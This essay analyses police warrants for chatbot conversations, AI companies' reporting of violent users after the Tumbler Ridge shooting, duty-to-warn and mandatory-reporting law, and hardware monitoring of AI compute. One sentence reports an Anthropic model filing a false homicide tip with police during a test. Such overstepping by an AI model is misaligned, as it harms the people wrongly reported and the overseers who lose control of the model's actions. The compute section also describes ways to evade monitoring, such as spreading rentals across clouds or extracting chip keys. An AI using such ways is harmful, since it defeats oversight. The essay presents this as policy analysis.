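Suppose someone mails ricin, a poison, to a judge. Laboratory tests suggest that the sender made it during the first week of March. The police have no suspect, so they ask for a warrant ordering an AI company to identify every user who asked about ricin that week and to hand over the conversations.

Probable cause requires a "fair probability" that the company has the records and that they contain evidence of the crime. The police have good evidence of a crime but no evidence that the sender used a chatbot, let alone this company's. In *Chatrie*, the police at least had video of the robber apparently talking on a phone.

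The request is weak. Suppose the service has 100 million users a week and one in 20,000 of them mentions ricin. The company would hand over the conversations of 5,000 people, mostly students, crime novelists, worried parents and viewers of television dramas. Even if the sender were certainly among them, the chance that any one of them was the sender would be one in 5,000, compared with about one in 19 in the Midlothian circle.

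The government's best answer is that it needs probable cause for the database, not for each person in it. It made a similar argument in *Chatrie*, saying that Google probably had information that would help solve the robbery. But in *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a warrant to search a bar did not entitle police to search each customer. Reading 5,000 people's conversations because one of them may be a poisoner looks much like searching everyone in the bar.

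"Asked about ricin" is less precise than a circle on a map, even though the warrant names one poison and one week and so may seem to satisfy particularity. A search for the word "ricin" would find a student's essay and miss someone who asked about poisons from castor beans. Software that searched by topic would catch more disguised questions, but somebody would have to decide what counted as a disguised question. A chat also contains much more than a search query, and a person who asked one question about ricin may have spent the rest of the conversation discussing a divorce.

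Courts disagree about whether the company's scan would itself be too broad. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that geofence warrants are general warrants because Google has to search every user's account to answer them. Kerr disagrees in his 2025 article *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, arguing that breadth depends on how much the filter lets officers see, however large the database. Kerr's approach seems better suited to electronic records, because under the Fifth Circuit's approach a company could never lawfully look for even the most distinctive sentence. But the ricin warrant would probably fail under either approach, because the filter lets through 5,000 people.

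Keyword warrants have worked best when police had a much more distinctive search term to look for. After arsonists killed five members of a family in Denver in 2020, police asked Google who had searched for the house's address in the previous 15 days. Google found 61 searches from eight accounts, which led police to the killers. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court found the warrant specific enough. It assumed, without deciding, that the warrant lacked probable cause for each account, and admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

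Police in Pennsylvania asked Google who had searched for a rape victim's name or address in the week before the attack. Someone had searched for her address twice a few hours before it, which led police to John Kurtz. The state's supreme court upheld his conviction in December 2025. Three justices wrote that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches. That reasoning looks doubtful after *Chatrie*, because it depends on the idea that people give up their privacy by choosing to use Google.

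Very few innocent people look up a particular private address, whereas thousands are curious about a famous poison. The police in the ricin case could narrow their request to users who had also asked about the judge's home, or who had typed an unusual phrase from the letter that came with the poison. The company could first report how many accounts matched, without names or text. If there were four, the police could return to the magistrate and explain why they needed each conversation. If there were 4,000, they would need a different approach. The magistrate's second review would supply the judicial check that Jackson found missing from the Virginia warrant.

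No such refinement would help if nobody had yet sent any poison and the police only wanted to know who was thinking about it. They would have no crime to seek evidence of, since an interest in ricin is not a crime. Specific intelligence that someone was about to attack might justify an emergency search, but a general fear of poisoners would not. A warrant to an AI company can therefore help to catch someone who has already acted, or whom the police have other reasons to suspect, but it cannot authorise routine screening of everybody's conversations for the first sign of a plan.

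## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and when an AI company should call the police

An AI company can search its users' chats for people planning crimes without a warrant, and then decide whether to call the police. In 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a Canadian teenager's conversations about gun violence, and the company decided not to call the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. AI companies have since come under pressure to report more users, and courts and legislators are considering whether to require it.

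### What is established and what is alleged

OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. It did not tell the police, because it judged that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). She opened a second account, which the company eventually discovered. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that she then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before shooting herself.

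The people suing OpenAI allege that in 2025 two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. *The Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by Mint, gave a similar account from people familiar with the matter, in which OpenAI's leaders decided against contacting them. In September *Mother Jones* published what it described as conversations in which ChatGPT discussed how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on that article, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*. No court has yet tested any of this evidence.

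British Columbia also alleges that a call to the police could have prevented the shooting. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize guns from someone who appears dangerous, even if that person has committed no crime, so a report could have led officers to do more than talk to the shooter. But nobody knows whether officers would have found enough to act on, or whether the effect of any action would have lasted the eight months until the shooting.

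OpenAI says that use of the account fell in November 2025 from about 30 messages a day to about three, and stayed there, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The province and the local school district cite a record of more than 29,000 messages, so the two sides are apparently counting different things. OpenAI has asked the judge to keep the full record sealed, arguing that publication could harm the police investigation. The province and the district want to black out only the sensitive parts.

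### The apology and the lawsuits

In a letter to the town, Altman apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its procedures and would report the same account if it appeared today. It now has a direct contact at the cybercrime centre of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The office of Canada's AI minister said in September that it was too early to call such measures sufficient.

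On 21 September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for negligence and for designing an unsafe product. The province wants the company to pay for a new school and mental-health services and to release the chat logs, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. Eby had earlier accused OpenAI of abandoning mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away*, 2026). By November, one federal judge had 41 suits before her from bereaved families, survivors, the province and the school district.

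OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. It argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot and that the law on defective products does not apply because ChatGPT is a service. It also argues that it should not have to warn the authorities about credible threats the way psychotherapists do (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If the suits survive, OpenAI wants a court in British Columbia to hear them. The province wants to keep the litigation in California because the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). The judge will hear arguments about the location on 17 December.

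### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two and a half months after the shooting, describes the process roughly as follows.

1. Software scans conversations and users' behaviour for signs of danger. It includes classifiers, AI models that reason about the text, and lists of banned terms or content.
2. A trained employee reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The employee can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules that justifies a ban, or pass the case on.
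3. Investigators examine the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm, using structured criteria. They consult mental-health and behavioural experts about the difficult ones.
4. If the conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI's rules, as Gizmodo reported them earlier, also let reviewers contact the police about an imminent threat to others. The larger change is that a user no longer has to mention the target, the weapon and the time of an attack before OpenAI will report them. This matters here because the messages apparently never named the school. The shooting happened eight months after the ban, so if OpenAI would now report Van Rootselaar, it must be reading "imminent" quite loosely.

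Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI's post does not mention any way to contest a report to the police. A user might learn of the report only when officers arrive.

Before the shooting, OpenAI referred only about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Mint. In the summer of 2025, staff from several departments met to discuss around ten cases and agree on criteria for referral. The investigations team wanted to contact the police far more often. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, argued for more privacy. The company pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

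The cases at that meeting show how hard the judgement is. OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours acting out an attack on his school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. As far as the employees knew, he had not hurt anyone, but that does not prove the decision right. Reviewers have to decide based on what they know at the time, and a map of a real school and a photograph of a gun would worry most people.

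OpenAI has since made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in a single quarter, the third of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make about 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times the earlier number. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it has not published how many led to an arrest, concerned a specific victim, or turned out to be mistaken. Its first six-monthly safety report, due in early 2027, may include those figures, though the company has not promised them.

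### Anthropic's wider permission

Anthropic's published standard is broader and vaguer. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows disclosure to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*). A separate policy on government requests refers to emergencies that "may result in imminent physical harm or death" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb*, 2026). The privacy policy therefore covers property damage and does not require imminent danger. OpenAI's post commits it to notifying the police when a case meets its threshold, whereas Anthropic's policy only permits disclosure.

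Anthropic says it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". It has not explained what criteria led to its most recent known referral, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. Anthropic's transparency report lists no emergency requests from the police in the second half of 2025, but it leaves out referrals the company makes on its own initiative, so it cannot show whether Anthropic gave the police anything urgent in those six months.

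American law mostly leaves companies to decide when to call the police. The Stored Communications Act lets an online service disclose messages when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) points out that the law sets no specific safety standard that companies must follow.

### What the referrals led to

A case in Palm Beach, Florida, provides the best evidence that a referral can help. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the chats to the county sheriff. Detectives compared them with messages he had sent directly to the woman, judged the threat credible and arrested him on 29 May 2026, according to 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). Zhou's lawyer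 later said that Zhou owned no guns. Zhou pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

The referral may still have been slow. The sheriff's office received the chats only about six days before the arrest. Tom's Hardware dates Zhou's message to March, while 虎嗅网 dates the threats to May. If he wrote in March, his deadline had passed long before his arrest.

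Two other arrests depended more heavily on the chats. In Lee County, also in Florida, Anthropic reported a woman who wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day. She told deputies that she had used Claude as a diary, and she faces a felony charge. In San Antonio, the FBI alerted police that someone had asked questions in an Anthropic chat on 11 August about shooting at a nearby elementary school. Police arrested a 22-year-old man on a felony charge of making a terroristic threat. Tom's Hardware does not say who told the FBI. News reports give no final outcome for either case.

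Other people came under suspicion without facing charges. A San Francisco man wrote to Claude on 14 August that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". Anthropic banned him and told the police four days later. By early September, the police had not arrested or charged him. In South Korea, a man angry at Claude's answers threatened on 24 November to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Police searched his home on 2 December, with a special forces unit on standby, and found nothing. He said he had been swearing at the software as a joke.

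In Brazil the authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI reported chats in which he had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He denies guilt, though a court document may eventually show how serious the danger was. His lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because someone who writes a violent sentence in answer to the chatbot's suggestion looks very different from someone who raises the subject himself.

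### Can someone threaten a chatbot?

To be a crime, a threat usually has to reach somebody. Florida's law covers written or electronic threats that a person sends, posts or transmits "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Prosecutors in Lee County can argue that a chat meets this condition because Anthropic's policies disclose that its employees may read it. The woman's description of a diary suggests the obvious defence that she was writing for herself.

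The user's state of mind also matters under the First Amendment. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that to punish someone for a threat, the state must show that the person at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. A user who thinks nobody will read their messages can hardly disregard that risk. These prosecutions may therefore become easier as AI companies tell users more clearly about human review.

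Zhou's case was simpler because he had also sent messages to the woman. The Korean case is harder to classify because the man wrote about attacking a company to that company's own chatbot, which is somewhat like sending the company a threat. Police there were still considering whether he had committed any crime, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026).

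Words can be good evidence of danger without being a criminal threat. Someone who privately writes a realistic plan to kill a named person is more worrying than someone who posts an angry boast, even though the boast fits the definition of a threat better. Whether a company refers someone to the police should therefore depend on how dangerous the person seems, and police need ways to respond without a charge, such as a welfare visit or a judge's order to remove guns.

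### Finding 120 attackers among 1.2 billion users

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, and one in 10 million of them, or 120 people, will attempt a serious attack in the coming year. Suppose also that the software flags 99% of these attackers, which is a very generous assumption, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

The software would correctly flag about 119 attackers and wrongly flag about 1.2 million other people, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be right. A company that sent every flag to the police would overwhelm them with reports about novelists, angry teenagers and people with frightening thoughts they will never act on.

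Human review changes this a lot. If an employee needed ten minutes for each flag and the software flagged nobody twice, the company would need about 110 full-time reviewers, which a large AI company could easily afford. Suppose they recognised 90% of the attackers and referred one in every thousand innocent people whose chats they read. The police would receive about 107 reports on attackers and 1,200 on innocent people, so roughly one report in 12 would be right. If they instead referred one innocent person in a hundred, there would be 12,000 mistaken reports and only about one report in 113 would be right.

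These results depend on reviewers being able to correct the software's mistakes. But reviewers haven't met the user and often read the same ambiguous words that misled the software, so their judgement may be much worse than in the example. Review would also expose the chats of 1.2 million innocent people to strangers.

Under the same assumptions, OpenAI's current pace of about 800 referrals a year would mean that its reviewers dismissed more than 99.9% of flags. The real proportion of correct referrals may be higher than in the example, because many reports concern threats to a partner or relative, and such violence is far more common than mass attacks.

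Better software would help, but the reviewers would still be necessary. In early tests, a new OpenAI classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images and still found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). A similar improvement here would still leave more than 600,000 false flags. The software had also already flagged Van Rootselaar, and the response in her case depended on what people decided afterwards.

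An AI system should not call the police by itself either. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models filed a false homicide tip with police in Philadelphia during an automated test. The company told the police 81 days later, according to Freedom Bunker.

### A duty to warn

The present system leaves the company to decide whether to call the police. Its reviewers can use their judgement, but the company also decides how much risk other people must accept, and it has commercial reasons to protect users' trust and avoid bad publicity.

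One alternative is to treat AI companies somewhat like therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

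California later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable victim". Even if a court treated OpenAI like a therapist, the families from Tumbler Ridge would have difficulty showing whom the company should have warned if the messages never mentioned the school. *Tarasoff* also shows that a referral to the police may not prevent a killing, because the police knew about Poddar and released him.

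There is a reasonable case for extending the duty, because many people confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, and a company that employs investigators and consults behavioural experts knows far more than an ordinary bystander. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist, which is true but does not settle whether a new duty would be wise. A stronger objection is that a reviewer may have only a few pages of text from a stranger, whereas a therapist has usually spent hours with a patient.

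Courts would also have to avoid rewarding ignorance, because a company liable only for dangers that its reviewers had noticed could reduce its liability by reviewing fewer conversations. In litigation over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company asked the court in November to dismiss the amended claims as well.

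### Mandatory reporting and Canada's Bill C-34

A legislature could instead require companies to report dangerous users to a public authority. American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. These reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which reviews them and passes them to the police.

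Violent conversations would be harder to report in this way because possessing an abuse image is itself a crime, while most violent writing is legal. Companies would also be likely to over-report, as banks do. Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, thinks AI developers could help prevent violence by notifying the police, but warns that reporting every suspicious message could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, according to The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*.

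Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, four months after the shooting. The bill would create a digital regulator and give AI chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), companies would have to lower the risk that chatbots produce harmful content and set up crisis intervention protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. A protocol could mean showing the user a helpline, contacting a parent or calling the police. The published descriptions do not mention a general duty to report dangerous users to the police, so the bill might not have required a call about Van Rootselaar.

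The bill's reach is also uncertain. The law firm Osler explains that it covers publicly accessible online systems that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user, even if they weren't designed to. ChatGPT and Claude could well qualify. The rules would apply to a service if its number of users reached a threshold that has yet to be set, or if the cabinet decided that it posed a significant risk. A model that someone runs privately at home would probably fall outside the definition, which requires a system to communicate over the internet.

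The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings and was still taking evidence on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026). The bill must then pass its remaining stages in both houses. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association fears that online platforms would suppress lawful speech to avoid fines, and the responsible minister says he is open to reasonable amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

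British Columbia's attorney general also wants changes to the Criminal Code. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), Diab thinks these changes are unnecessary because the existing offences and the duties in C-34 would be enough for police and prosecutors.

### Police visits and people who need help

A mistaken referral can do serious harm. Officers who expect a gunman may arrive armed and frightened, and the person who opens the door may be unwell. Even a calm visit can humiliate a family or lead to someone losing a job. With 1,200 mistaken referrals a year, as in the more optimistic example above, a few visits might well end in injury or death.

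The fear of being reported to the police may also stop people from asking for help. Someone with violent thoughts might describe them to a chatbot long before telling a doctor, and the chatbot could encourage them to see one. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI does not refer people to the police for threatening only themselves. But a frightened user may not know that, and people who think about killing others often think about suicide too.

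The best evidence for this worry comes from therapy. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of danger had raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients confided less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is far from conclusive because states differ in many other ways, and it may not apply to chatbots, which cannot treat violent patients as therapists can. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting always reduces killings.

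Companies can sometimes take a less drastic step than calling the police, such as notifying parents. OpenAI may do this when a teenager's account is linked to a parent's. Its post about teenage users quotes the head of Moonshot, a violence-prevention organisation that advised the company, who calls such notice a critical first step. This would suit a lonely teenager with disturbing fantasies better than a police raid. It would be a bad choice if the parents were the likely victims, and Van Rootselaar's first victims included her mother.

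A specialist body could handle many of these cases better than the police. It could receive reports from every AI company, check them against other information, and refer some people to mental-health services and only the most dangerous to the police. To discourage companies from over-reporting to protect themselves, the law could penalise them for failing to follow a sound procedure rather than for every attacker they miss.

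### When a company's search becomes the state's

A company that searches its users' chats because a law requires it may count as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules let private railways choose whether to perform some drug tests. The Supreme Court still treated those tests as government searches, because the rules strongly encouraged them and gave the government access to the results.

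American law on child sexual abuse material avoids much of this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it. Federal appeals courts have generally held that such scanning remains a private search. A law on violent threats could also require only reporting, although companies might then look less carefully. If Congress instead ordered them to scan every conversation for dangerous users, judges would probably regard the scanning as a government search of millions of people without individualised suspicion. The government would have to defend it as an exception to the warrant rule, and would probably lose if the main purpose were to catch criminals.

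It also matters whether a company employee reads a conversation before the police do. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material but that no Google employee had looked at. Other appeals courts disagree, because the software compares a file with one that somebody has already seen. A classifier's flag that a conversation is dangerous is much less certain than a match, so police would have a weaker legal case for opening an unread chat without a warrant. A law that required reports only after an employee had read the conversation and judged it dangerous would reduce this legal risk and keep most false flags from reaching the police.

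These limits would do little to protect users in other countries. Foreigners abroad generally cannot rely on the Fourth Amendment. The FBI received the Korean and Brazilian users' messages and passed them to those users' governments.

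## Monitoring the computing power behind AI

When an AI company decides whether to report a user, somebody has to read what the user wrote. Some researchers and legislators would rather monitor the chips that train and run AI models than users' conversations. How much privacy this protects depends mainly on how many chips it takes to trigger monitoring.

### Why regulators look at chips

AI chips are easier to monitor than algorithms or data sets, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make good ones. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that TSMC dominates the manufacture of AI chips, Nvidia dominates their design, and ASML and a few other companies dominate production of the machines that make them. High-end AI chips for data centres also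 made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers.

Training the most advanced models takes many of these chips in a few places, often more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Each H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a load that large is hard to hide from a power company.

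Computation is also a rough guide to what a model can do, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Laws and treaty proposals therefore set thresholds in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs.

### How many chips a threshold covers

An H100 has a rated speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) is a reasonable figure for training. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or roughly 32,000 chips running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 32,000 would cost about $1 billion, and no private individual would come under such a rule.

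A run at a threshold a thousand times lower takes about 32 chips, which would cost $1 million to buy. Renting them for the run at, say, $3 an hour each would cost about $207,000, which small firms and university groups can afford.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that they tend towards the lower figures. The table converts some of the thresholds into numbers of chips, using the speed assumed above.

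| Operations in training | Source of the threshold | What happens above it | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked | The developer reports to the government | 32,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The developer has extra safety duties | 3,200 |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban | 320 |
| 10^23 | Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | Only a joint international laboratory may train the model | 32 |
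| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | The developer needs approval and monitoring | 3 |
| 10^21 | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty | International regulation | 1, for only 29 days |

At the bottom of the table, an international treaty would regulate a model that a student could train by renting computing power for a month for about $2,100.

### Checking customers and counting operations

The mildest proposal is that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, should identify their large customers. The monitor sees each customer's name, owners, means of payment and chip-hours used, but doesn't need to see code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version in which the cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the threshold. A customer could evade this by renting a tenth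 of the chips from each of ten companies, unless the companies compared their records. A customer could also lie if asked what the chips were for.

The United States came close to requiring such checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would have had to ask Americans some questions too, to establish which customers were foreign. Commerce had not finalised the rule when Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked Biden's AI order, on which the reporting requirement was based. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, but no final rule seems to have followed.

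Export controls may be bringing back customer checks. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 that began to block Chinese companies from using chip clusters large enough to train advanced models. A cloud company can hardly refuse Chinese customers without checking who its customers are.

Biden's order required reports on large training runs from developers using more than 10^26 operations, and from the owners of very large clusters (about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed). From such reports, a government learns who is training a model and on what scale, but does not get the model or anyone's chats. It also has to trust what developers report. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check whether the figures are right or whether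 a developer has left out a run.

Monitoring electricity use is a partial way to detect AI training. A meter doesn't show what the computers are working on, which is good for privacy but makes it impossible to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Nobody has published a false-positive rate for this method. Monitoring is also useless at low computing thresholds, because 32 H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten electric kettles.

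Looking for small clusters by their heat would also raise a legal problem. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house to look for a marijuana grower's lamps. Inspectors would face much less legal risk photographing the heat of a suspected data centre from the air than photographing the heat of somebody's garage.

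Cloud companies can learn more by combining data on power use with data on network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that software trained on such measurements has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. A cloud company running 100,000 jobs a day would still mislabel about 5,000 of them, but it could ignore all except the few that used thousands of chips. False alarms are therefore a small problem when the chip threshold is high and a larger one as it falls. The 95% accuracy was also measured on customers who were not trying to disguise what they were doing.

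### Chips that report on themselves

A government could have the chip report where it is instead of relying on the owner. The usual method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Beijing is roughly 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a message from a Singapore server to a chip in Beijing and back would take at least 45 milliseconds. The owner can add delay to make the chip seem further away, but not closer.

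An opinion article in the Washington Examiner says that developers have demonstrated location verification on H100s and can tell which country a chip is in. The monitor learns the chip's approximate location but nothing about the work it is doing. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a smuggler who extracted the key could put it in another machine near the server and ship the chip anywhere.

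Chips could also record how much they compute. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. One proposal would replace them with about 10,000 tiny circuits spread across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another proposal would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it would handle everything going in and out. The processor might send a monitor only a total, but it would still handle the user's data, so privacy would depend on its software.

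*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that chips stop automatically at a limit. A related proposal, offline licensing, would make chips work only while they held a valid licence. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a company by declining to renew them. That power would be useful in an emergency, but a government might also be tempted to use it against a company it disliked.

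### Re-running the work and inspecting the building

An inspector who knows the total amount of computing a chip did still doesn't know whether the owner described the work honestly. The inspector can check by repeating some of the work. The developer keeps a log of its jobs and saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the computation for each from the copy saved at its start, and compares the result with the next copy.

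Suppose a developer hides a forbidden run by entering false descriptions for 5% of its intervals, and that re-running a false entry always exposes it. An inspector who checks 60 intervals at random will find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. But the inspector needs the code and data for those intervals, which may include trade secrets or text from users. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running them in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, though they concede that building one is "a tall order".

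They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Groups that jointly train a model of 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) would ordinarily exchange about 200 gigabytes of corrections after each step. A million words of text take up only about six megabytes. A slow connection would therefore let each group answer users' questions but make it very inefficient for the groups to train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the cables without examining the code. However, researchers are getting better at training with less communication, so the limit could become less effective.

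The most intrusive system is inspection under a treaty. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that chips report their use directly to an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is stricter. MIRI believes that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. The treaty would let people keep using existing models but forbid them to hold more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and about five years to reach the ban at 10^24.

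Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies would search for undeclared ones. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras without new technology. They would learn who works at a site and how the company has built it, but not what the machines are computing. American law would have to authorise the visits, as it does for chemical weapons inspectors. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. Governments that signed a treaty soon would therefore have to rely mostly on the most intrusive methods.

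### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are the form of hardware monitoring closest to becoming American law. The Chip Security Act would require them only for chips that leave the United States, and is meant to stop smugglers from getting advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, days after prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

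Accounts of the committee's version differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from the House committee on China, says the bill requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill does not force companies to install location-tracking technology or a remote off switch, and that it lets Commerce waive some of the rules.

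The requirement appears to have become looser between drafts. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". The version published by the House Rules Committee (2026) the following June calls for one that can reliably show whether a chip "has been illegally diverted". A company might meet the second requirement by having someone regularly count its chips. Both versions gave Commerce a year to impose the requirement.

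Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill since the summer, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). By November, the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to its inclusion; he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Eastland describes the current requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress had not yet published or passed the final defence bill.

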